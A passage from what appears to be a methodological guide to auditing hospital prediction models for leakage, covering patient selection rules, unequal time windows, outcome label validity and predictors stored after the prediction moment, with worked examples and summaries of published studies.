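Suppose the developers test the 24-hour mortality model on 20,000 admissions from one year but keep only stays of at least 48 hours. The counts of excluded stays are invented.

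| | In hospital at hour 24 | Left or died before hour 48 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged alive | 19,500 | 4,000 | 15,500 |
| Died | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Death rate | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The death rate barely changes, so comparing it before and after applying the rule would not reveal the problem. But the rule removes a fifth of the deaths, all within a day of the prediction, when a senior review would have been most urgent. It also removes 4,000 people who were well enough to go home, many of whom would have been easy to score correctly. The AUROC could rise or fall, depending on how well the model ranks the removed patients.

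Requiring survival to day 30 causes a similar problem in a model that predicts readmission. The model runs at discharge, when nobody knows which patients will die within 30 days. If developers drop those patients from the test data, they cannot check how the model scores some of the frailest people leaving the hospital. They can instead keep these patients and either treat death as a separate outcome or predict a single combined outcome of death or readmission.

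Defining a cohort by an average measurement can also introduce future information. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* describes a study of weight and heart disease in which researchers might classify patients by their average body mass index over the whole follow-up. Someone who was overweight at the start and then lost weight because of undiagnosed heart disease could be classified as normal weight. A cohort of overweight patients defined this way would leave out some of those who became ill.

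*Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours in intensive care, patients with more than 30% of their data missing, and patients whose diagnosis was judged invalid at discharge. The first rule is harmless if alerts begin at hour 24, and the second is harmless if the developers counted only data from before each alert. The third can't be right for a live alert, because staff treat patients for suspected sepsis days before anyone decides that the diagnosis was wrong.

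A rule for selecting patients is legitimate when it uses only facts known at the time of prediction and the live system applies the same rule. For example, requiring a 48-hour stay is correct for a model that first runs at hour 48. Developers can often fix a bad rule by changing the time of prediction or using older facts. For a heart model, Albu and colleagues suggest starting predictions when the patient reaches the cardiology ward, or selecting patients by diagnosis codes from earlier admissions.

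Sometimes the outcome really is unknown, for instance because a patient moved to another hospital. Leaving such patients out may be unavoidable, but the auditor can calculate how much their outcomes could change the results. If 100 of the 20,000 patients were transferred and 500 of the other 19,900 died, the death rate lies between 2.5% (if all 100 survived) and 3.0% (if all 100 died). The auditor can recalculate the model's performance under the same two assumptions.

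### When hour zero is

A rule about hour 24 depends on what counts as hour 0, which could be arrival in the emergency department, the admission order or arrival on the ward. *Comparing indicators of disease severity among patients presenting to hospital*, a study of urinary tract infections, found that the recorded admission time depended partly on how long staff took to enter the admission. Observations and treatments could therefore appear before the recorded admission time.

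Suppose two patients arrive at noon, and staff record one admission at 2 pm and the other at 8 pm. Twenty-four hours after their recorded admissions, the first patient has been in hospital for 26 hours and the second for 32. To find this problem, the auditor measures the gap between the first observation and the recorded admission for every patient, then compares the gaps between wards, times of day and weekdays. If the gaps vary widely, the first observation may be a better starting point, provided the live system can use it too.

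### Unequal time windows

In the sepsis models that Lasko and colleagues criticise, records end at onset for patients with sepsis and at discharge for everyone else. An example with eight patients shows how large the effect of this difference can be. Four develop sepsis, at hours 6, 10, 14 and 20. The other four never do, and they leave after 48, 72, 96 and 120 hours. The developers score each patient at the end of the record.

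Consider a model that ignores all medical information and ranks the patients only by hours since admission, treating fewer hours as higher risk. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and in all 16 the patient with sepsis has fewer hours, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the developers instead score everyone at hour 4, all eight patients have the same value, every pair is a tie, which counts as half, and the AUROC is 0.5.

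| Patients with sepsis scored at | Patients without sepsis scored at | AUROC from hours alone |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Discharge | 1.0 |
| Onset | A random hour of the stay | 0.83 on average |
| Onset | The onset hour of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis | 0.5 on average |
| Hour 4 | Hour 4 | 0.5 |

Choosing a random hour for each patient without sepsis, a common fix, removes only part of the effect here. Sepsis begins at hour 12.5 on average. For the patient who stays 48 hours, a random hour falls before a randomly chosen sepsis patient's onset 12.5/48 = 26% of the time, and for the patient who stays 120 hours, only 10% of the time. The average across all four patients is 17%, so ranking patients by hour alone still orders 83% of the pairs correctly.

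Developers continue to use this design. *Explainable machine learning model for in-hospital hypoglycemia risk* uses the last normal glucose reading before the first low one for patients who had an episode, and a randomly chosen normal reading for the others. Even if the hours match, the first group's data come from just before the event. *Temporal bias in case-control design* points out that this exaggerates the importance of features close to the outcome, and that clinicians making a diagnosis do not have a record timed this way.

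Leaving the hour out of the predictors does not solve the problem, because other predictors, such as the number of blood tests so far, increase with time. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, showed this with a simple linear model of hospital death on 49,909 admissions in an earlier version of MIMIC. The predictors summarised the previous 12 hours. The model had an AUROC of 0.963 when trained and tested 24 hours before death or discharge, but the same model did significantly worse when tested 12 hours after admission. The first test contained mostly easy cases, because patients a day from discharge usually look healthier than patients a day from death.

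Training on such data can also produce a worse model. Sherman and colleagues compared two models in a realistic test, with repeated predictions from admission onwards. The model trained on times counted forward from admission had an AUROC of 0.882, and the one trained on times counted back from death or discharge had 0.831. They accept that developers may use the outcome to choose training examples, but not to choose test examples. They also point out that if total length of stay is among the predictors, the developers must have looked back from the end of the stay, because nobody knows its length while the patient is still in hospital.

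The size of the effect varies between hospitals. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV and tested them there and on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. They ended the records of patients without sepsis either at discharge (or day 7, if earlier) or at the onset hour of a randomly paired patient with sepsis. On MIMIC-IV, matching to the onset hour lowered the AUROC by 0.14 when the model scored each patient once, six hours before the end of the record, and by 0.06 when it scored every hour. In Berlin, matching made little difference with either scoring method.

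Matching had the opposite effect when Do and colleagues used each patient's highest score from the whole stay. It raised the AUROC by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin. Patients who stay longer are more likely to get a high score by chance. If a healthy patient independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour, the chance of at least one is 21% over 24 hours and 70% over 120. Sherman and colleagues' realistic test also used each patient's highest score, so length of stay probably affected its results too.

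Do and colleagues nevertheless prefer hourly scoring without matching, because clinicians monitor patients right up to discharge. This is persuasive for a model that runs every hour, since it will also produce scores in the easy hours before discharge. But those hours can raise the average even when the model does badly on the first day, so the auditor should also report performance for each day of the stay. A model that runs once should be tested at the hour it runs. Counting back from onset reflects neither use, with or without matching, because nobody on the ward knows when sepsis will begin.

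To check for unequal windows, the auditor calculates the AUROC in the test data using hours since admission as the only predictor. If every patient is scored at the same hour, the AUROC must be 0.5. If patients are scored every hour, it may differ somewhat from 0.5 because the risk of sepsis changes during a stay, but a value near 0 or 1 means that the scoring times need an explanation.

The auditor also has to check which hours the developers left out. The discrimination analysis in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* counts the 12 hours before an arrest as positive and drops all earlier hours from the same patients. The dropped hours may be the hardest to classify, because the patient may already be deteriorating while the arrest is still more than 12 hours away. The paper discloses this rule and counts alarms over the whole stay. An auditor would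 recalculate the AUROC with the dropped hours included as negatives, because an alert during them would be a false alarm under the model's own 12-hour definition.

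## Checking that the outcome label measures what it should

Even when a test includes the right patients and scores them at the right time, it measures only how well the model predicts the outcome label. To check whether the label is right, the auditor needs other evidence of what happened to the patients, such as laboratory results, chart notes or a different definition of the same illness.

### Diagnosis codes that miss or invent cases

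For some conditions, a blood test shows whether the patient had the problem, so auditors can check diagnosis codes against it. Researchers did this for 59,298 admissions to the SickKids children's hospital in Toronto, 24,639 to Stanford's children's hospital in California and 159,985 to Stanford's adult hospital. They labelled each admission for seven conditions, including kidney injury, high potassium and low blood sugar, once from its diagnosis codes and again from its test results, at several levels of severity. On average, the codes were present for only 20% of the cases found by the tests (sensitivity) and correctly absent from 98% of admissions without the condition (specificity).

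Coding also differed greatly between the two children's hospitals. Admissions at Stanford had higher odds of having the relevant code for all seven conditions, with odds ratios from 2.2 for neutropenia (a shortage of one type of white blood cell) to 18.4 for high potassium. If 1% of admissions at the other hospital had a code, an odds ratio of 18.4 would mean about 16% had it at Stanford. The labels based on test results differed much less, and the patients were similar in age, sex, length of stay and death rate, so most of the gap probably came from coding habits.

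Coding habits can also differ within a hospital. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results also had more codes, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.87. At SickKids, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36. A model trained on such codes could learn which wards code thoroughly instead of which patients are ill.

Laboratory labels depend on how often a hospital tests patients and which results it counts as normal. SickKids ordered fewer tests per day than the other hospital, and an untested patient cannot have an abnormal result. The hospitals also used different normal ranges, so the same platelet count could be normal in one and abnormal in the other. An auditor should therefore apply fixed numerical limits instead of the laboratory's "abnormal" flag, and count untested patients separately.

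Label errors can also make an accurate model seem inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the codes have the average sensitivity and specificity above. Coders would label 20 of the 100 ill patients and about 14 of the 900 others. A model that flagged exactly the 100 ill patients would then appear to have a sensitivity of 59% (20 of 34) and a positive predictive value of 20%. A less accurate model could score higher if it had learned which patients coders tend to label.

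When no single test can confirm an illness, developers can define the outcome label by combining several kinds of clinical data. HealthDay's *EHR-based definition of pediatric sepsis demonstrates strong validity* (2026) reports that one such definition, for sepsis in children, had higher sensitivity than administrative codes and comparable specificity.

### Reviewing a sample of charts

Clinicians read a sample of charts to find out how often the label is wrong. The auditor first writes a definition of the outcome that reviewers can apply and sets the lowest acceptable accuracy for the label. The auditor then draws one random sample from the patients with the label and another from those without it. Two reviewers read each chart without seeing the label or the model's score, and a senior clinician settles disagreements. The auditor should report how often the reviewers agreed, because frequent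 disagreement means the definition is unclear or the charts contain too little information.

Here is an invented review of a kidney injury label in a cohort of 20,000 admissions.

| | Charts read | Real cases found | Share (95% interval) | Estimated real cases in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the label (600) | 100 | 85 | 85% (77%–91%) | 510 |
| Without the label (19,400) | 200 | 6 | 3% (1.4%–6.4%) | 582 |

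The label's sensitivity is 47%, since it found 510 of the 1,092 patients with kidney injury. The other 582 were in the unlabelled group, which is so large that an error rate of only 3% produces more missed cases than the label found. An auditor who read only the labelled charts would not see these cases and would conclude that the label was good, because 85% of the labelled patients had kidney injury.

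That estimate is rough, because the interval for the unlabelled group runs from about 270 to 1,240 missed cases, so the sensitivity could be anywhere between 29% and 65%. Reading more unlabelled charts would narrow the range, and concentrating on patients who are likely to be missed cases, such as those whose creatinine rose, makes this more efficient. The auditor then has to weight each group by its share of the cohort, or the review will exaggerate the number of missed cases.

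### A stand-in for the real target

A label can be accurately recorded and still be the wrong thing to predict. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor for consideration.

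The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost data are easy to obtain and sicker people usually have higher costs, so cost was a reasonable label, and a common one in the industry.

The algorithm was built to predict cost, and Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar costs. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But around the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients receive less care because of poverty, distrust and how doctors treat them.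 Because the algorithm accurately predicted these lower costs, it ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients.

A count of recorded conditions could be biased, because a condition is counted only if a doctor sees the patient and enters the diagnosis. The team therefore also compared test results and found that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes control, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

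To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
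|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The table is a better guide than the simulation to what a new label can achieve, because the simulation used each patient's actual later health, which is unknown when a model makes its prediction. Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could explain.

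The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label combining health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers then offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. In 2020, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compared the same three labels on only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reported that a sample this small is enough to pick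 the least biased label.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the check compares cost with use of care, but comparing cost with illness exposed the fault.

To test whether the label is a stand-in, the auditor writes down what the hospital wants to know, what the database records, and everything that must happen for the first to be recorded as the second. Suppose developers use transfer to intensive care as the label for deterioration. For a deteriorating patient to be transferred, someone must notice the decline, a bed must be free, and the patient must want intensive care. A patient who deteriorates when the unit is full gets the label "no". The auditor then compares patients with similar predicted risks on another measure that is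 closer to the target and comes from a different process, as the blood tests did in the cost study.

### Labels calculated from the predictors

Some developers calculate the label with a formula and then give the model the same numbers as inputs. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, audited two public datasets of autism questionnaires on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. The answers to each questionnaire's ten items add up to a score, and the label depends on that score. In the toddler dataset, all 728 children who scored above 3 have the label "autistic traits" and none of the other 326 do, so a model that receives the answers only has to learn to add them up.

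Ben Ammar and Karamti merged the toddlers with 6,075 older children and adults and removed the predictors in stages.

| Predictors | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score, answers and demographics | 1.000 |
| Answers and demographics | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 |
| Demographics only, older group alone | 0.733 |
| Demographics only, toddlers alone | 0.615 |

Removing the score is not enough, because a model can still work it out from the answers. Even the AUROC of 0.766 is too high. About 69% of the toddlers have the positive label, compared with only 30% of the older group, so a model can gain accuracy by using age to infer which dataset a person came from. Without age, the AUROC fell to 0.536, close to chance.

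In the older group, 1,076 of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or more do not have the positive label, so Ben Ammar and Karamti call the cut-off of 6 approximate for that group. But their models made virtually no errors when given the score, which would be surprising if those 1,076 people were true exceptions. A cut-off of 7 could explain both results. An auditor can check this by tabulating the label at each score.

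Hospital labels often come from formulas too. Developers may define kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, or sepsis by a combination of cultures, antibiotics and failing organs. Creatinine is still a legitimate predictor of kidney injury if the model uses values from before the prediction moment and the label depends on later ones, but not if both use the same measurement. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies and found that 122 detected or classified disease that was already present, with predictors and label from about the same time. Only 46 clearly predicted a later outcome.

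The auditor asks the developers for the exact rule that defines the label and the time of every measurement it uses, then applies the rule to the predictors alone. If this reproduces the labels, the predictors already contain the information that defines the outcome. Retraining the model without those predictors shows how much of its score depended on them. A lower score does not prove leakage, because an earlier creatinine value can legitimately help predict a later one, so the auditor has to check the measurement times to determine whether leakage occurred.

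### Old events counted as new

Hospitals often record the same event several times. After a suicide attempt, a patient may get the same diagnosis code in the emergency department, on the ward and at a follow-up visit. If developers use the first code as a predictor and a later one as the outcome, the evaluation can count an attempt that has already happened as a correct prediction.

Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, measured how often repeated suicide attempt codes referred to the same attempt at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They sampled 300 patients who had two such codes between 1 and 90 days apart. Two reviewers, supervised by a senior clinician, read the notes behind 1,015 pairs of consecutive codes. In 835 pairs (82%), both codes referred to the same attempt. In a smaller sample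 with no upper limit on the time between codes, the share was 71%.

The setting and the time since the earlier code best indicated whether a later code referred to a new attempt. When staff entered the later code outside an emergency department, it referred to a new attempt only 3% of the time. Across all settings, the figure was 4% for codes entered within a week of the earlier one and 93% for those entered more than 13 weeks after it. The team had set a target of 90% in advance and met it by counting a code as a new attempt only if it came from an emergency department at least five days after the previous code.

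The rule does more to exclude false events than to avoid missing real ones. Of the 180 pairs that referred to separate attempts, 24 had their later code recorded outside the emergency department, so the rule would discard at least 13% of the real repeat attempts. Bentley and colleagues also warn that the rule's accuracy may differ in other health systems. The usual alternative, predicting only a patient's first attempt, avoids the duplicates but leaves out people who have attempted suicide before, who are among those at highest risk.

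The study did not measure how much repeated codes inflate a model's score, but a hypothetical example shows how much they could. Suppose 100 patients in a test set have a second code, of which 82 are repeats and 18 record new attempts. The model flags all 82 patients with repeated codes, because they have just been in hospital, and 5 of the 18 who made a new attempt. Its measured sensitivity is 87%, but its sensitivity for new attempts is 28%.

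The same check works for falls, overdoses, infections and any other event that staff may record more than once. For each positive label, the auditor finds the last record of the same event before the prediction moment and calculates the gap. If many gaps are short, reviewers read a sample of those charts.

### One sepsis model under three definitions

Even a carefully built label reflects only one of several possible definitions of the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in a silent trial at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The hospitals had trained it on their own records using Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. The team compared the same scores, from 198,494 hospital visits, with labels based on Sepsis-3 and two other definitions.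 SEP-1 is the basis for reporting hospital quality to Medicare, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public health definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ failure.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
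| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Compared with chance, the model tested by Dutta and colleagues performed better on SEP-1 than on Sepsis-3, with an AUPRC about 13 times the chance level for SEP-1 and 8 times for Sepsis-3. SEP-1 also had the highest AUROC. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, where its AUPRC was highest, but Sepsis-3 labels more than twice as many visits as SEP-1, which raises the AUPRC expected by chance. The model may do better on SEP-1 because that definition relies on signs such as a fast pulse and abnormal temperature, which the model receives directly as inputs.

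The choice of definition matters more for some patients than for others. For people admitted after an operation, the AUROC was 0.84 with Sepsis-3, 0.91 with SEP-1 and 0.60 with the Adult Sepsis Event, although this group had only 55 SEP-1 cases. The team checked its queries and definitions on 35 randomly chosen records. Even if all 35 were correct, up to about 8% of records could still be wrong.

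The choice of definition can affect the score as much as the choice of hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested locally tuned versions of the same model at four US health systems, using Sepsis-3 throughout, and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The AUROC varied about as much between definitions at Mass General Brigham. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the label is the same. As Dutta and colleagues note, Epic's first sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in one evaluation with a label based on SEP-1, and 0.83 in another, at a different hospital, with diagnosis codes.

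### Testing a label's sensitivity to its definition

An auditor can repeat this comparison for any model whose scores the hospital has stored, without retraining it.

1. Before looking at results, ask clinicians for two or three other definitions they would accept. These might use a different list of codes, a stricter laboratory limit or a longer time window.
2. Apply each definition to the same test patients and keep the model's scores unchanged. If a definition moves the time of onset, remove any scores from after the new onset.
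3. Count the cases under each definition, and count how many patients are cases under one but not another.
4. Recalculate every measure in the protocol, including calibration and net benefit at the chosen threshold.
5. Review a sample of charts from the patients on whom the definitions disagree, since these explain any change in the results.
6. Choose the definition that best matches the patients the alert is meant to help, even if another gives a higher score, and report the results for all of them.

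Even death in hospital needs testing as a label, because it depends on where patients die. Someone who leaves for a hospice and dies two days later counts as a survivor. Suppose the 24-hour mortality model scores 20,000 patients, of whom 500 die in hospital and another 200 leave for a hospice. The model flags 1,820 patients, including 280 of those who die in hospital and 120 of those who go to a hospice.

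| | Death in hospital | Death in hospital or discharge to a hospice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 22% |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.010 | 0.016 |

The alert prompts a senior doctor to check, among other things, whether staff know the patient's wishes. People close to entering a hospice also need a conversation about their wishes, so the hospital has good reason to prefer the broader label. But if the predicted risks add up to 500, they match the number of deaths in hospital and are too low for the broader outcome, which is 40% more common. The developers would have to recalibrate the model before the hospital could use the 5% threshold with the broader label.

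## Finding predictors that were recorded too late

Even when a model is tested on the right patients with a sound label, its test score can be misleading if its predictors include entries that staff made after the prediction moment. To find these entries, the auditor has to check when each one was stored and became readable, not when the event happened, because hospitals often record events hours or weeks later.

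### The admissibility rule

Call the prediction moment t and the storage time of an entry s. The model may use the entry only if s ≤ t. A predictor derived from several entries, with storage times s₁ to sₙ, is admissible only if every one of them meets this condition:

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≤ t

Suppose a severity score for hour 24 combines a pulse and blood pressure stored at hour 23 with a creatinine result stored at hour 26. The score cannot be calculated until hour 26, so a model that predicts at hour 24 must not use it. The developers can keep the score if they recalculate it with the last creatinine result available at hour 24.

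*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rule by giving each source a 1 if it is available at the prediction moment and a 0 if not. A derived predictor takes the lowest value among its sources. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from online course data, adds two safeguards. Its program records the latest time of any entry behind each group of predictors and stops if that time falls after the cutoff. It also removes entries made after the cutoff from every data source before combining the sources. The order matters because combining can hide late entries. If developers count a patient's blood tests over the whole stay and attach the total to the admission record, the total carries the admission date and passes any date filter they apply later.

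The rule covers values as well as entries. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, insist that the final value in a database cannot be substituted for the one visible earlier. Suppose the laboratory releases a potassium of 6.1 at hour 20 and corrects it to 4.1 at hour 30. A live model at hour 24 would have received 6.1. Albu and colleagues warn that most record systems keep no full history of changes, and that the extracted time may be that of the last change. Filtering at hour 24 by the time of the last change would drop this result, while filtering by the time of creation would keep it with the corrected value of 4.1, which is a leak.

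Albu and colleagues recommend dating outcome labels such as kidney injury by when the blood sample was taken, because that time best reflects the patient's condition. They recommend using the time the value was stored only for predictors.

### Why event times, billing codes and admission flags mislead

A laboratory test can be dated by at least five events: the doctor's order, the scheduled sample collection, the actual collection, and the release of the preliminary and final results. A positive microbiology result often arrives more than a day after the sample is taken. If developers date the result by the sample collection, the model receives evidence of infection that the ward did not yet have.

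Nursing entries are less regular. In one example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse types an observation at 10:13 and enters its time as 8:20, an estimate of when the visit took place. In another, the nurse completes a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software sets the task's time to 8:00, the start of the shift. If staff entered the true minute, only about one entry in 60 would fall on the exact hour, so a much larger share suggests preset times. An entry on the exact hour can also be for a task that was planned but never done.

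A field named "result time" may not contain the actual time of the result. *Challenges in detecting and predicting adverse drug events*, which analysed records from German university hospitals, found laboratory values with identical times for ordering, sampling, receipt, analysis and result. Requiring precise, interpretable times reduced the sample so much that the researchers postponed the analyses that depended on them. An auditor can check for this problem by calculating the time between sampling and result for every test. If most of these differences are zero, at least one of the two recorded times is wrong.

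Billing codes are worse because they often don't show when they were entered. A procedure code usually carries the time of the procedure, but coders may enter or revise it after discharge, and the delay for the same code can vary between patients. Diagnosis codes usually have no timestamp.

In the US, coders also mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. This flag shows whether the illness had begun by then, not whether the diagnosis had been recorded, so it can't identify which codes are safe to use as predictors. Ramadan and colleagues point out that, under federal instructions, coders assign the flag after they assign the code. For example, a tumour that a scan reveals on day 3 was present on admission, but no model could have used the diagnosis on day 1.

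When an entry has no usable time, Albu and colleagues suggest treating it as stored at the end of the period it belongs to. This means the end of the shift for a nurse's entry with a preset time, the end of the day for a drug order with only a date, and the end of the admission for a diagnosis code. They also allow a less cautious time, such as noon for drug orders if doctors place nearly all of them in the morning.

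### Predicting death from diagnosis codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues trained and tested models that used only diagnosis codes on 422,534 MIMIC admissions of 180,640 patients. The patient died in hospital in 8,417 of these admissions (2.0%). They split the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for a random forest and 0.973 for gradient boosting.

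The codes with the largest weights in the logistic regression included these:

| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain, with deep coma | 390 | 29–5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160–302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13–948 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83–116 |
| Ruptured abdominal aneurysm | 31 | 15–65 |

An odds ratio of 98 raises a patient's risk of death from 2% to about 67%, if all other codes stay the same. In both tree-based models, the four most important codes included do-not-resuscitate status, palliative care and acute respiratory failure.

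Some suspicious codes have no obvious link with death, so an auditor who searches only for codes that sound fatal would miss them. For example, a superficial corneal injury was the 17th most important predictor in the gradient boosting model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may document minor complaints mainly when a patient is stable, so the code marks patients who are likely to survive.

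The study shows that these codes can predict death on their own, but not how much of the 0.97 is due to leakage. Some of these codes are for conditions that doctors know about soon after admission, such as diabetes or a broken leg, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on those codes alone. They also did not measure how much the codes would add to a model that already had blood tests and vital signs.

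The team's finding that 37 of 92 same-admission models used such codes shows that the practice is common in much-cited MIMIC studies, but it does not show how much the practice inflated each result. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital data are no better, but say they have no evidence for this.

Developers who want to use diagnoses as predictors can take codes from earlier admissions, provided nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer. They can also use the problem list, where doctors enter diagnoses during care, if each entry has a timestamp. MIMIC does not include the problem list.

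### Searching for late predictors, step by step

The auditor begins with a table of every predictor, its source and its timing. Part of the table for the 24-hour mortality model might look like this:

| Predictor | Source and time used by the developers | When it becomes readable | Admissible at hour 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Admission record, at admission | At admission | Yes |
| Latest creatinine | Laboratory, time of sample | When the laboratory releases the result | Only results released by hour 24 |
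| Consciousness score | Nursing chart, time of visit | When the nurse saves the entry | Only entries saved by hour 24 |
| On a ventilator | Procedure code, start of procedure | Between the procedure and some time after discharge | No; use ventilator settings |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis code, no time | After discharge | No; use earlier admissions |
| Antibiotic order | Pharmacy, date only | At an unknown hour that day | Only orders from earlier days |
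| Severity score | Calculated from pulse, blood pressure and creatinine | When the last of the three does | Only if all three are |

The table is only as reliable as the documentation behind it. Searching field names for suspicious words is quicker, but it misses some fields. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* (Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli, 2026) used data from a cancer screening trial. Several models given all the numeric fields identified ovarian cancer with an AUROC near 1.0. The researchers then searched for field names related to exit status, eligibility and follow-up, read the field descriptions and removed the suspicious fields. Groups of blood markers then reached 0.71 at best, but a group of clinical and lifestyle fields still reached 0.973. The paper attributes this to well-established risk factors. An auditor should trace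 each field before accepting that explanation, because a missed administrative field would produce the same result.

Next, the auditor deletes every entry stored after the prediction moment, rebuilds the rows and runs the unchanged model on them. The new score better estimates how the model would perform on the ward. The auditor can also count how many patients' values changed for each predictor. If the latest creatinine differs in 3,000 of 20,000 patients, the developers almost certainly selected results by when the sample was taken rather than when the result was stored.

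The cut can't find values that staff later overwrote, and it fails if the storage times are wrong. Mixing up local and universal time, for example, moves entries in Boston by five hours in winter. Albu and colleagues regard a few measurements dated before admission or after discharge as normal, but a large number as a sign that the extraction has shifted the dates.

The auditor then tests each predictor alone, both its value and whether it is present. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If 60% of the patients who died and 1% of the survivors have a palliative care code in the 20,000 admissions with 500 deaths, the code's AUROC is (0.60 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.80, which few predictors recorded before the prediction is made reach on their own.

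A leaking predictor that few patients have looks harmless by this measure. If 10 of the 500 patients who died (2%) and no survivors have a code for brain death, the code's AUROC is (0.02 + 1.00)/2 = 0.51, although every patient with the code died. The auditor should therefore also calculate the share of patients with each predictor who had the outcome, and list the predictors for which nearly all or nearly none did.

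Testing each predictor alone also covers non-medical fields. Lasko and colleagues describe datasets in which developers collect patients with and without a disease from separate sources and number them in sequence, so that a low patient number predicts the disease. Albu and colleagues recommend fitting a trial model as well and checking which predictors matter most. If a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of a bloodstream infection in this admission, the query for past infections may have included the present one. Neither check is likely to find leakage spread over dozens of predictors that each reveal only a little of the outcome, and both will flag some legitimately strong predictors.

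In the fourth step, the developers retrain the model without the suspect predictors and keep everything else the same. They should remove all the suspect predictors together and then restore them one at a time. If two predictors, such as total length of stay and the number of daily weighings, carry the same late information, removing only one may change nothing.

In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) found a leak in their earlier work. Their model predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. They checked when each input was recorded and excluded diagnosis codes, which have no timestamps in MIMIC. They also checked the fields describing the stay and found its total length in intensive care stored alongside age and sex. That length is not known at hour 48, and longer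 stays were associated with death.

After Uddin and colleagues removed the leak, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, and from 0.840 to 0.820 in a simpler version of the model. They changed the scaling of some inputs at the same time, so they do not attribute the whole drop to the leak. The original AUROC of 0.853 would not have alarmed a reader, and the model scored higher without the leak, between 0.878 and 0.900 on MIMIC, after they redesigned how it represents each measurement. The size of an AUROC is therefore weak evidence for or against a leak.

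Retraining without the suspect predictors can't show by itself whether they leak the outcome. Performance may fall sharply because those predictors held legitimate information, or only slightly because other predictors contain the same leak.

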